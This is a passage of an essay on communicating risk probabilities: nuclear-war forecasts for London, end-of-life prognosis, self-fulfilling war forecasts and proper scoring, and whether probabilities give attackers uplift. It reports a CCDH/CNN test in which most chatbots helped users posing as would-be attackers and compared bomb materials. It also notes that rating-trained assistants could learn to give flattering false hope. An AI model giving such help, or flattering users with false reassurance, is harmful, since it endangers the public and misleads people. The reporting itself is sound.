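The two estimates of the chance of a nuclear exchange are fairly close but rest on different reasoning. One of the Samotsvety forecasters started from a risk of about 0.1% a year and multiplied it by ten because of the invasion. Scoblic estimated a 5% chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. He also doubted the group's claim that new ways of calming a crisis had made the world safer since the Cold War. The group linked this claim to a page about the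 Washington-Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963.

The biggest disagreement is about the chance that a nuclear war would reach London. The group put it at 18%, which implies that a nuclear war already under way would probably spare the city. Scoblic objected that strategists have argued since the early Cold War about whether anyone could control such a war, and have almost no data. The forecasters replied that ignorance doesn't justify a figure near 50%. They argued that if there are four possible outcomes, such as an accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe and an attack on London, someone with no idea which will happen should give each 25%. Scoblic answered that the result depends on how one divides the outcomes, since splitting "contained in Ukraine" into three would make London look safer. He is right about that, so the 18% is mostly a judgment about how leaders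 would behave.

The 25% chance of failing to get out is for someone who follows the news and leaves at an early warning sign. For a Londoner who would stay whatever happened, that chance is 100%, and the risk rises to 94 in a million. When the forecasters explained that they had early warning signs in mind, Scoblic accepted that escape was more likely than he had assumed, but wondered how many readers would leave and stay away for months. In the comments on Samotsvety's estimate, a New Yorker without a car asked whether the forecasters were assuming that people could leave immediately.

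Scoblic checked the 78% with a blast simulator. He found that one small "tactical" weapon would kill only about 8% of people in central London, but thought 78% reasonable for an attack that might involve larger weapons.

The combined figure also depended heavily on how the group combined its forecasts. The group dropped the highest and lowest of its eight estimates, and the rest ranged from 7 to 61 in a million. Including all eight would have lowered the combined figure to 3.1 in a million, because one forecaster had put the risk at one in ten billion and the group's averaging method gives extreme estimates a lot of influence.

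### Should anyone have left?

Samotsvety calculated that someone with 50 years left to live who takes a 24-in-a-million risk of death loses, on average, about 10 hours of life. Scoblic's figure is equivalent to about a week of lost life. In *Ukraine Post #8*, the blogger thezvi estimated a risk of about 100 in a million for the month, equivalent to nearly two days, and did not think the risk justified leaving.

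Someone who would have had to rent a second home and give up a month's pay should probably have stayed on any of these estimates, but someone who could have worked from their parents' house in Wales, at little expense, could reasonably have gone. For most people the decision was the same at 24 in a million as at 370 in a million, so the number was useful even though the forecasters disagreed by a factor of 15. The worried Londoner's 1% would have meant losing about six months of life on average, far more than any of these estimates implied.

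The right figure to act on can be higher than the best guess, because the guess may be far too low. One forecaster thought there was a 20% chance his or her estimate was ten times too low and a 5% chance it was a hundred times too low. A commenter pointed out that the average would then be nearly eight times the published figure (0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.75). The forecaster decided these doubts were exaggerated and the estimate should roughly double, which makes the loss about 20 hours.

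In October 2022, after Russia had threatened to use nuclear weapons, Samotsvety estimated a 0.02% chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in the next one to three months. It again got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. When it asked its forecasters directly about October alone, their combined answer was 0.066%, though the probability should be lower for a shorter period. The group considers a threefold discrepancy fairly normal for events this unlikely.

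The October update also recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. By the group's estimates, London would then have had about a 0.36% chance of being hit over the following months, and a resident who stayed would have lost about seven weeks of life on average. An assistant could likewise give a frightened user a low number for now and name a specific event that should change their mind, so that they could stop checking the news every hour.

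Scoblic also argued that measuring nuclear war in lost hours "trivializes the apocalypse" and could lead politicians to neglect it. This is a good reason to give a government more than that figure. But a Londoner choosing between two places to sleep needs some way to compare a tiny risk with an ordinary drawback.

Comparisons with other risks help if they are correct. An average person in England has roughly a 24-in-a-million chance of dying on a given day, though for a 20-year-old it is closer to one in a million. thezvi compared a yearly risk of 0.05% to a 56-year-old's risk of dying within a year, but the 56-year-old's risk is about ten times as high. An assistant that offers a comparison should calculate it instead of relying on what sounds right.

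### What doctors expect and what they tell patients

Unlike the estimate of 24 in a million, a doctor's prognosis can be checked against the date the patient died. Christakis and Lamont (2000) found that most of doctors' survival predictions for hospice patients were too optimistic. On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival.

That average is so high mainly because many patients died soon after the prediction. If a doctor predicts 40 days and the patient dies after five, the prediction is eight times the actual survival, although the error is only five weeks. Predictions averaged about eight times actual survival for patients who died within 30 days, but were too short on average for the few who lived more than six months. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* also found errors in both directions across 17 studies. Predictions were too long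 in most of them, by up to 93 days when comparing medians, but too short by 86 days in one.

Doctors who had known a patient longer made more errors, so Christakis and Lamont suggest asking an experienced, less attached doctor for a second opinion. An assistant has no history with the patient, but it could still be too optimistic, for example if it is trying to comfort the user.

In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis (2001) asked doctors for their best estimate of how long each patient would live, and later what they would say if the patient insisted on an estimate. Doctors said they would give their real estimate to 37% of the 300 patients, a different one to 40% and none to 23%. About 70% of the altered estimates were too optimistic.

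The median patient lived 26 days. The doctors' median estimate was 75 days, and the median they said they would tell patients was 90. Most of the gap therefore came from the doctors' sincere overestimates, and deliberate optimism added only about two weeks. The 90-day figure reflects what doctors in 1996 said they would tell patients, and real conversations may have gone differently.

Doctors seem to do better when they estimate a probability. A commentary from CancerNetwork describes a large American study that asked doctors for each patient's chance of surviving two months and six months. The doctors' errors showed no clear bias towards optimism or pessimism. The patients differed from those in the hospices, so the form of the question may explain only part of the improvement.

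### Do patients benefit from knowing?

In *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences*, Weeks, Cook and colleagues (1998) studied 917 patients with advanced lung or colon cancer. Some patients put their own risk of dying within six months at 10% or more. The others, who expected to survive that long, had 2.6 times the odds of choosing life-extending treatment rather than care aimed at comfort. For example, if a third of the less optimistic patients preferred life-extending treatment, about 57% of the more optimistic ones would.

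Patients who preferred life-extending treatment were more likely to get aggressive care, but they were no more likely to survive six months once the researchers accounted for severity of illness. Many may therefore have accepted unpleasant treatment because they misunderstood their chances. But the study can't establish this, because patients determined to fight the disease might also be more likely to expect to live.

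Between 2002 and 2008, interviewers asked 590 American patients with advanced cancer whether they would want to know how long they had left. Seventy-one percent said yes, but only 18% remembered a doctor giving them an estimate. Patients who remembered one typically expected to live 12 months, compared with 48 months for the others. Both groups were too optimistic, since the median patient died after 5.4 months. Those who remembered an estimate had typically been told six months, so many seem to have hoped to outlive it.

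These patients trusted their doctors as much as the others did and were no more anxious. They were sadder, but the difference became too small to distinguish from chance after the researchers adjusted for age, type of cancer and other factors. This is reassuring, but doctors may have chosen to tell these patients because they expected them to cope best. In an experiment with videos of acted consultations, patients rated doctors who gave bad news as less compassionate and less trustworthy than optimistic ones. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings could therefore teach it to give false hope.

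The evidence that disclosure improves understanding is more consistent. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* covers five studies of this, and in all five, patients who had received a prognosis understood their situation better.

All this evidence comes from doctors, who have the patient's records, can see how the patient reacts and will usually meet them again. An assistant typically has a few typed sentences and may never hear from the user again, so the same number could cause more distress.

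### Why a median needs a spread

Suppose a user's mother has a disease with a median survival of 12 months, and her grandson's wedding is in six months. The median means that half of patients die within 12 months, but many people would take it as how long she will live and conclude that she will be at the wedding.

If the risk of death is the same every month, she has a 29% chance of dying before the wedding. If the couple move it to two months from now, the chance falls to 11%. With another disease, the median could also be 12 months, but most patients might die between nine and 16 months after diagnosis. She would then almost certainly be at the wedding, and there would be little reason to move it.

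If her risk of death stays constant and she is still alive a year later, her median survival from that point is another 12 months.

Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, tested giving a prognosis as a range of survival times. They asked cancer specialists how long the worst-off 10%, the middle and the best-off 10% of patients like theirs would live. The estimates for 102 patients were well calibrated, with about one patient in ten dying sooner than the estimate for the worst-off 10%.

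An assistant could use the same form. For the disease with a constant risk, it might write, "About one in ten people in her situation die within two months, half die within a year, and one in ten live more than three years. Her doctors may be able to narrow this down." The family can then prepare for an early death without giving up hope that she will live for years.

### Who is asking, and have they asked?

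Someone who types "What is the median survival for stage 4 pancreatic cancer?" should get the figure, along with how widely survival varies. "How long does my mother have?" is less clear, because the user may want numbers or may want to know what the next few weeks will be like. The assistant could ask which would help. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer* describes a trial in which staff checked whether patients were ready for a prognosis before discussing it, and the patients' understanding improved. That doesn't show that the check caused the improvement, but asking takes only one extra message from the user.

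Other users haven't asked for a number. If a man with advanced pancreatic cancer asks for recipes that are easy to digest, the assistant shouldn't add survival statistics. But if he says he will spend his savings because he expects chemotherapy to cure him by the summer, the assistant should tell him that chemotherapy for his cancer is usually given to slow the disease rather than cure it, then offer figures if he wants them. This corrects the belief he is about to act on without giving him a number he may not want.

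A user who doesn't ask about their risk of death may still want to know it. *Advanced cancer patients' understanding of prognostic information* (Derry, Reid and Prigerson, 2019) notes that distressed patients may avoid asking because they fear the answer, and that clinicians may be less likely to tell them. It also notes that stress can affect how people process complicated medical information.

Someone in crisis rarely needs a number first. A user who can hear air raid sirens needs to know where to shelter. A user who got a terminal diagnosis an hour ago and can't stop shaking may need help calling a friend, and the assistant can give survival figures later if the user still wants them. If a user may be thinking of suicide, the assistant should deal with their immediate safety first. Requests for the lethality of a method are a separate problem, which a later section covers.

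But a low number can calm someone down. The Londoner who feared a 1% risk would probably have worried less after seeing the figure of 24 in a million. An assistant that withheld it to avoid upsetting them would have prolonged their worry.

### The right not to know

Nearly three in ten of the 590 cancer patients didn't want an estimate of how long they had left. The usual argument for respecting this is that people are entitled to decide how to spend the end of their lives, including whether to spend it thinking about a number. One objection is that they can't know what they are turning down. Another is that other people may depend on them. For example, a single parent who doesn't know that death is close may not arrange for someone to look after the children.

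An assistant may leave a figure out to respect a user's right not to know, but that right doesn't permit it to give a false one. Telling a user "Nobody can say how long you have" is misleading if good statistics exist and the assistant could explain them. The assistant could instead say "There are survival figures for this, and I can go through them whenever you want", which is true and leaves the choice with the user.

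As with refusals, the assistant has to be consistent in offering to give a number. If it offered only when the prognosis was poor, people could take the offer as a warning. It should make the same offer for an early skin cancer, which nearly everyone survives, as for an advanced pancreatic cancer.

When a patient's relative asks, two people's wishes matter. A daughter may want the survival figures so that she can take leave from work, while her mother has told everyone she doesn't want to hear them. The assistant can answer the daughter, since her mother's wish doesn't oblige her to stay ignorant. But if the daughter then asks for help writing a cheerful message telling her mother that the doctors expect a full recovery, the assistant should instead suggest a kind message that doesn't mention the prognosis.

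## Can a forecast of violence help cause it or prevent it?

A forecast of war can reach the people who decide whether to fight and may affect their decision, whereas telling a patient the survival figures for a cancer does little to change them. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes how a rumor that a sound bank is about to fail can make depositors withdraw their money until it does. A forecast can also be self-defeating, if it prompts people to prevent the event. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "performative" for any prediction that influences the outcome it predicts.

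### How a forecast could change the outcome

A government that fears an attack may attack first. Suppose it would lose 100,000 people if its rival struck first, 60,000 if it struck first itself, and none if there were no war. If it put the chance of a rival attack above 60%, it would lose fewer people on average by attacking than by waiting. A forecast of 65% could therefore start a war that neither side wanted. The rival can make the same calculation, so if both governments read the forecast, each has a reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear.

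If a forecast causes panic, ordinary people empty their bank accounts, leave the country or buy up food. This does harm even if no attack comes. It may also make an attack more likely, because a country with a failing economy is easier to defeat.

A high forecast can also discourage people who could prevent the violence. A mediator who hears that war is 95% likely may cancel a trip as pointless. That would be a mistake if the talks could cut the risk to 85%, because that reduction would prevent as many wars on average as one from 15% to 5%. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, lists this kind of resignation among the dangers of pessimistic forecasts that people trust.

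An early warning can help prevent violence if someone acts on it. A government can reinforce a border, expose the attacker's plan or offer a concession. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) reports that news about tensions between countries typically increases well before a war, sometimes more than a year ahead. A warning can therefore come early enough to be useful, but the study doesn't show that anyone has used one to prevent a war.

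### Can a public forecast still be accurate?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because if a forecaster adjusted a forecast for people's reactions, people would react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can still be correct after people react to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes this history and extends the result.

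Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster announces and *f(p)* the actual chance of the event once people have heard the forecast. The forecast is accurate if *p = f(p)*, in which case *p* is called a fixed point of *f*. If *f* has no jumps, it must have at least one fixed point. The difference *f(p) − p* can't be negative when *p* is 0 or positive when *p* is 1, so it must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1.

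Suppose a forecast of war causes fear that makes war more likely, so that if a forecaster announces a probability *p*, the actual chance of war becomes *f(p) = 0.04 + 0.2p*. The chance is 4% if the forecaster announces 0% and 24% if the forecaster announces 100%. The forecast is accurate when it equals the resulting chance, and solving *p = 0.04 + 0.2p* gives 5%. A forecaster who started at 30% and repeatedly changed the forecast to match the resulting chance would move to 10%, 6% and 5.2%, getting closer to 5% each time.

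Now suppose warnings lead people to prevent attacks, so that the chance of an attack is *f(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p* when the forecaster announces a probability *p*. The accurate forecast is 20%, because announcing 20% makes the chance 20%. If the forecaster announces 30%, the chance falls to 15%. Over 100 such crises there would be about 15 attacks, and the forecaster would seem to have exaggerated the danger by a factor of two. But announcing 0% each time would have led to about 30 attacks, so the warnings that seemed exaggerated would have prevented about 15.

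A forecaster who cared only about prevention might announce 60%, since the formula then gives no attacks. This probably wouldn't work for long, because after ten warnings and no attacks people would stop reacting and the risk would rise again.

There can also be several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run:

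*f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)*

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of these forecasts would be accurate. The 60% forecast is a tipping point. If the newspaper announces 55%, the chance of a run is slightly lower, at 53.8%. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match, the forecast will drift down to 10%. A forecast that starts at 65% will drift up to 90%.

Either 10% or 90% would be accurate if the newspaper published it, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, although 90% would ruin far more banks. An assistant's developer would in effect make this choice, perhaps without noticing, since the result can depend on which forecast the assistant happened to give first. Choosing the accurate forecast that leads to the least harm seems reasonable and isn't dishonest. But the developer would need to know how people would react to each forecast, and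 nobody knows that for a war.

Sometimes no single number is accurate. Suppose a government mobilizes its army only if the forecast chance of an attack is at least 20%, and mobilizing cuts the actual chance from 30% to 10%. Any forecast below 20% is then too low, and any forecast of 20% or more is too high. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that an accurate public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies.

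Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around this by randomizing. In the mobilization example, the forecaster could flip a coin and announce either 19.9% or 20%. The forecasts and the rate of attacks would both average about 20%, so the forecasts would look well calibrated, but whether the government mobilized would depend on a coin toss. Perdomo warns that forecasts can match outcomes and still be undesirable.

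### Why a good score can reward the wrong number

The Brier score is proper only if the forecast can't affect the event. When it can, a forecaster may get a better expected score by announcing an inaccurate number. The table shows this for the two formulas above (lower scores are better).

| | Accurate forecast | Its expected score | Best-scoring forecast | Its expected score | Actual chance after that forecast |
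|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear raises the risk | 5% | 0.0475 | 0% | 0.040 | 4% |
| Warnings lower the risk | 20% | 0.160 | 27.5% | 0.149 | about 16% |

In both cases the inaccurate forecast makes the attack less likely, and rarer events are easier to forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. For yes-or-no events, they can design a scoring rule that makes the error arbitrarily small, but it penalizes mistakes enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

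The inaccurate forecasts in the table also happen to reduce violence, but a score could equally reward a forecast that increases it. For example, a published forecast of war might be accurate at either 10% or 95%, because the forecast itself changes the chance of war. The expected Brier scores would be 0.09 and 0.0475, and lower is better, so a system that chose forecasts only to get the best score would publish 95% and make war nearly certain.

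This incentive disappears if the forecaster can't gain by changing the outcome. One proposal is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Questions about past events also avoid the problem, since a model's answer today can't change whether a war started last year.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In January 2022, with Russian troops massed near Ukraine, the White House press secretary called an invasion "imminent", as RFE/RL reported. Because the warning was in words rather than numbers, Ukrainians had to guess how likely an invasion was and how soon it would come.

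In a video on 20 January, President Volodymyr Zelensky told people to stop withdrawing cash and stockpiling food, according to bne IntelliNews' *Zelenskiy plays down war fears as tensions continue to rise*. A week later he told foreign reporters that "panic" over Western warnings was hurting the economy, and called the evacuation of diplomats' families a mistake. Axios' *Ukraine's president criticizes West's "panic" over Russia* (2022) reports that he also asked the West to impose sanctions on Russia immediately. He seems to have wanted foreign governments to act on the danger while Ukrainians stayed calm, which is hard to achieve with a public forecast.

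The Americans hoped that predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine would prevent it. On 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that Russia was planning to invent a pretext and attack. The Christian Science Monitor's *Not to start a war but to prevent one* (2022) reports that he said the United States would be "relieved" if Russia changed course, and would gladly accept criticism for having been wrong.

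The warnings failed to prevent the war, but that doesn't show they had no effect. If they had lowered the chance of an invasion from 90% to 75%, an invasion would still have been likely.

That August, Zelensky explained to The Washington Post why he had not passed on the American warnings. He said that if he had told people in October to store food and set money aside, Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month and Russia would have conquered it "in three days". The $7 billion figure is doubtful, because a warning would presumably have cost less than a war, and Khurshudyan, in *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*, also quotes him putting the monthly loss after the full-scale invasion began at $5–7 billion.

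He also said that Ukrainians were taking money out of the economy from December through February. This fits his account of panic, but people may have been reacting to the Russian troops as well as to the American warnings.

Many Ukrainians were furious about the interview. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that people described what they would have done differently if they had known what was coming. The author Kateryna Babkina said that failing to warn civilians in threatened areas, especially families with children and elderly people, was "a crime". Some who understood the fear of causing panic still asked why the government had not prepared blood banks or dug trenches along the northern border. Others defended Zelensky, pointing out that the American warnings had been widely reported.

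Panic would have spread losses across the whole economy, while the people who suffered most from the lack of preparation lived in places that Russia attacked or occupied. An assistant that withholds an estimate to prevent panic makes a similar trade-off for its users, and the family that most needed to leave may be harmed as a result.

Zelensky also complained that the warnings were too general and came without enough weapons. A forecast can help prevent an attack only if someone who hears it has the means to act.

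### Do election forecasts keep people at home?

The best experiments on resignation come from elections. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) had 1,171 people play five rounds of a voting game. In each round, players joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote. They were told that voting would raise their team's chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw each team's expected share of the vote and its probability of winning.

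People voted less when the result looked more certain. A win probability 20 points from 50% lowered voting by about 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points from 50% lowered it by about 6.9. The expected vote share had no detectable effect. In a separate survey experiment, people who learned that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected a much bigger victory than people who saw the equivalent forecast, that the candidate would get 55% of the vote.

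This doesn't mean forecasts decided the 2016 presidential election. In the game, the researchers found no sign that being ahead discouraged people more than being behind, so a forecast that reached both sides equally might lower turnout without changing the winner. They argue that Democrats saw more of these forecasts, but they acknowledge in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* that they can't say whether the forecasts were decisive.

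The results are even harder to apply to war. A voter gives up very little by staying home, while someone who expects an attack on their city has strong reasons to act. Governments also make most of the decisions that start wars. The results are more relevant to people whose small contributions add up, such as donors to a peace campaign or citizens deciding whether to join a protest.

### What is the evidence from conflicts?

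Nobody seems to have published a study measuring whether public forecasts of conflict change the amount of conflict. Early-warning systems publish monthly forecasts, usually for every country at once, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers could take countries at similar risk, send mediators detailed warnings about a random half of them, and compare what happened. They would need many cases, and some people would reasonably object to withholding a warning.

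The closest historical case is a rating that Soviet officials used in secret. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes VRYAN, a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran from 1979. Its name stood for "Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack". The model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data to rate Soviet power against American power, which was always set at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45.

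The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leaders, reportedly received monthly reports based on the model. According to one claim in the partly redacted document, the country would have launched a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the rating falling below 40. If that is true, a low rating from a model built to warn of nuclear war could have led the Soviet Union to start one.

The Board found no evidence that the leaders had tied the model to any military plan, and said it was unclear how much the model influenced them. VRYAN's rating was a ratio of power, not a probability. It seems to have rested on the assumption that the United States would be inclined to attack if it became strong enough, so the model could measure Soviet weakness correctly and still be wrong about the danger. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that fear of war reached the Politburo and the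 General Staff, but historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to fighting.

The Board also criticized American analysts for being too certain that the Soviet fear wasn't real. It recommended giving leaders several possible explanations, each with a rough probability and an estimate of the harm if they wrongly dismissed it. For example, a 20% chance that Soviet leaders expected an attack would have been a good reason to make a military exercise look less threatening, even if propaganda was the more likely explanation.

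### One number for hundreds of millions of people

When one family in Taipei privately asks an assistant about the risk of war, the answer has almost no effect on whether China invades, so the assistant can ignore its own influence. But a developer chooses how its assistant will answer everyone who asks, so the developer also has to consider what happens if they all act on the same number.

Suppose a million families would leave Taiwan if they thought the chance of war was above 5%, and the true chance is 4%. If they make their own guesses, spread evenly between 1% and 7%, about a third of them will leave. If they all rely on the same assistant, none will leave if it gives 4%, but all of them will if it gives 6%. A shared forecast can keep many families from leaving needlessly, but a small error in it could cause far more to leave.

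People also react to what they expect others to do. A depositor who thinks a bank is safe may still withdraw their money after seeing a frightening forecast on the news, because they expect other depositors who saw it to do the same. An AI assistant's private answers can also become public if users post them or newspapers print them, as The Jerusalem Post did with the dates for an attack on Iran.

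Forecasts can also influence each other. On election night in 2018, a flaw in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly raised the Republicans' chance of winning the House to 60%. Westwood and colleagues note that their odds on the betting site PredictIt then moved above 50% and US government bond yields rose briefly. If an assistant adjusts its estimate to match a betting market, and traders then treat that estimate as independent confirmation, a mistake in either could spread to the other.

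*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, argues that a forecast's self-fulfilling effect is strongest when the people who see it also determine the outcome, as in financial markets. By that reasoning, an assistant's answers to the general public are more likely to cause a bank run than an invasion.

Even a private answer may have a large effect if the person asking has power over the event. A defense minister who asks whether a neighboring country is about to attack could order a pre-emptive strike because of the answer. If ministers on both sides use the same model, a single error could make each more afraid of the other.

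### Can better wording reduce the danger?

*Save 2050* recommends making forecasts conditional and presenting several scenarios side by side, so that readers don't treat one future as fixed. In the earlier example of warnings that prevent attacks, a forecaster could say "about 30% if nobody takes precautions, and about 20% given how people will probably respond". If the government then took strong action and no attack came, fewer people would call the warning a mistake.

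A conditional forecast can also affect whether the condition is met. A government that reads "The risk rises to 40% if the government mobilizes" might decide not to defend itself, even if mobilization and war are correlated only because governments mobilize when they are already in danger. The assistant should say whether it thinks the condition would change the risk or is only a sign that the risk has changed. It should also keep the figures rough because, as an earlier section noted, models have been less accurate on conditional questions.

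An AI assistant could also tell people what would lower the risk. If it tells an official that an attack is 20% likely, it could add which steps might make the attack less likely, such as a call between military commanders. Most users can't prevent a war, but they can reduce their own danger by finding the nearest shelter or packing documents. Having something to do might keep them from panicking, although nobody seems to have tested this.

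The advice also has to be safe if millions of people follow it. Keeping $200 in cash at home is sensible for one family, but if 20 million people withdrew that much in the same week, banks would have to pay out $4 billion. An assistant could suggest building up a small reserve over several calm months, and not suggest it once a run on the banks has started.

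## Could the number help someone do harm?

How much a probability could help someone who wants to hurt others depends on what it describes. The probability of an attack on a European capital this year gives an attacker almost no uplift, meaning help beyond what they could already find or do. But if someone lists several targets or methods and asks which is most likely to succeed, the answer is feedback on their plan and can give them real uplift.

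### Forecasting an attack and assessing a plan

The number of attacks in a city depends on how many groups try and how often they succeed. Suppose twenty groups a year plot against city A and a tenth of them succeed, while two groups plot against city B and half of them succeed. City A can expect two attacks a year and city B one. A traveller comparing the cities needs only those totals. Someone planning an attack would care about the success rate, which is five times as high in city B, so they would choose the wrong city if they relied on the totals.

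People planning an attack also learn little about it from a general forecast. The public is uncertain mainly about whether anyone will try, and the planners already know that.

Feedback on a plan can improve it quickly. Suppose a plan involves four decisions with three options each, or 81 combinations. If the decisions don't affect each other, the planner can find the best combination with nine probabilities, one for the original plan and one for each of the eight plans that change a single decision. The assistant would have improved the plan without explaining how to carry out any part of it. Verbal probabilities would work nearly as well, since "more likely" and "less likely" are enough to rank the options.

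Nobody seems to have shown that assistants can judge violent plans accurately, but their estimates could help someone do harm even if they are wrong. Even a mediocre adviser can spot an obvious flaw in a plan, and someone who was hesitating might go ahead after seeing an encouraging number, whether or not it was right.

A low probability of success might also deter someone from attempting an attack, but an assistant can get the same effect without a number by saying that such attacks often fail and that the people who attempt them usually end up dead or in prison. If it answers "8%" for a particular plan, it gives the planner a score to improve on.

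Asking whether a violent plan would succeed isn't always dangerous. Hardly anyone who asks "Would a Chinese invasion of Taiwan succeed?" could launch an invasion, and research institutes publish war games on the subject. The assistant should therefore consider whether the user, or someone like them, could carry out the plan.

Good forecasters often break a question into steps, and for terrorism one step is estimating the chance that an attempt succeeds. An assistant can use that estimate to work out a city's overall risk and leave the estimate out of its answer.

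The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American prediction markets, makes a similar distinction in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal on which bets to allow. It accepts that crime rates in a general area over a long period can help insurers and planners, but it considers bets on more specific crimes likely to encourage those crimes.

### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

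In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested whether chatbots would help someone who seemed to be planning violence, such as a school shooting, knife attack, assassination or bombing. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that in each conversation the researchers sent two messages suggesting a violent motive, then two requests for practical help, such as where to find a map of a school or buy a weapon. They collected 720 responses from ten chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys.

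Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases (68%).

The researchers didn't ask for probabilities of success, so the test is only indirect evidence of whether chatbots would give them. But Gemini and ChatGPT both came close by comparing how much harm different bomb materials would do, and ChatGPT offered to put the comparison in a chart. A chatbot that will make that comparison would probably also rank plans by their chance of success.

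Many of the requests would have been innocent on their own, since parents look for school maps and cooks buy knives. In one refusal, Claude said it was responding to the pattern of the user's questions, which had moved from revenge to past attacks to a particular school. A user could hide that pattern by asking each question in a new conversation.

The researchers apparently didn't send the same requests from users with no sign of a violent motive. A chatbot that refused to help anyone find a school would have done very well on this test, so the scores don't show which chatbots can tell violent users from ordinary ones. The scores also measure whether a chatbot helped, not how much it added to what a user could find with a search engine, such as a map. Meta and Microsoft later told reporters that they had made fixes, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models, so current versions may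 do better.

Some attackers have used chatbots. Security Management describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using one to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. Repeated feedback of this kind makes it dangerous for chatbots to assess plans, although nobody can know whether the attack would have happened without the chatbot.

After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a wounded child sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance". OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the shooting but had not told the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the ban, the attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

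### Forecasts about named private people

People can use even an accurate forecast about a private person to harm that person. Someone could send a neighbor a screenshot that reads "Chance that you die this year: 4%", and the neighbor would reasonably take it as a threat.

A user can also easily get a false number from an honest assistant by giving it false information. About 1.5% of American men aged 62 die within a year. If a user falsely says that a 62-year-old colleague has late-stage cancer, the assistant might put his chance of dying within a year at about 60%. The user can then crop out the question and show the office the AI's estimate. An employer or landlord could also misuse an estimate based on true information, by turning away someone who seems likely to fall ill.

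The assistant can avoid most of this harm by giving the figure for a group rather than a named person. "About 1.5% of American men aged 62 die within a year" is useless as a threat and reveals nothing about a particular colleague's health. Public figures are different because voters have an interest in whether a president will survive a term. Even then, the assistant shouldn't estimate the chance that an attack on the president would succeed at a particular event.

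A general refusal to discuss private people would fail some users who are in danger. A woman who asks "How likely is my ex-husband to kill me?" is asking about a private person's future crime. The base rate is very low, but her own risk may be much higher, so quoting it could falsely reassure her. Nurses and police use questionnaires for this, such as the Danger Assessment that the nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell developed in the 1980s. It asks about known warning signs, including past strangulation, a gun in the home and a recent separation. The assistant should explain those signs, take her fear seriously and help her reach a domestic violence service, which can assess the danger properly and plan with her.

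### When the user may be at risk of suicide

A person thinking of suicide who asks how likely a method is to kill them is asking about an event they control. A high figure could lead them to choose that method, while a low one could lead them to look for something more dangerous or make an attempt seem safe when it isn't. So the assistant should not say how likely a method is to kill or compare methods by lethality, in numbers or in words.

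The assistant should still keep talking with the user. It can ask directly whether they are thinking of suicide and whether they are safe now, encourage them to put distance between themselves and anything they might use, and help them contact a crisis line or someone they trust. It might also help to tell them that about nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

Some people ask about lethality for other reasons. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets needs to call a poison center or an ambulance at once, whatever the odds. An assistant can give national suicide rates and the evidence on prevention to a student writing about public health. A doctor or researcher who needs fatality rates by method can find them in medical journals, so a refusal delays them by a few minutes.

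### How a bet can pay for violence

Prediction markets sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 5 cents implies a chance of about 5%. Someone who buys 100,000 contracts on an attack at that price pays $5,000 and makes a profit of $95,000 if the attack happens. If they can carry out the attack, or pay someone who can, they now have a financial motive to do so.

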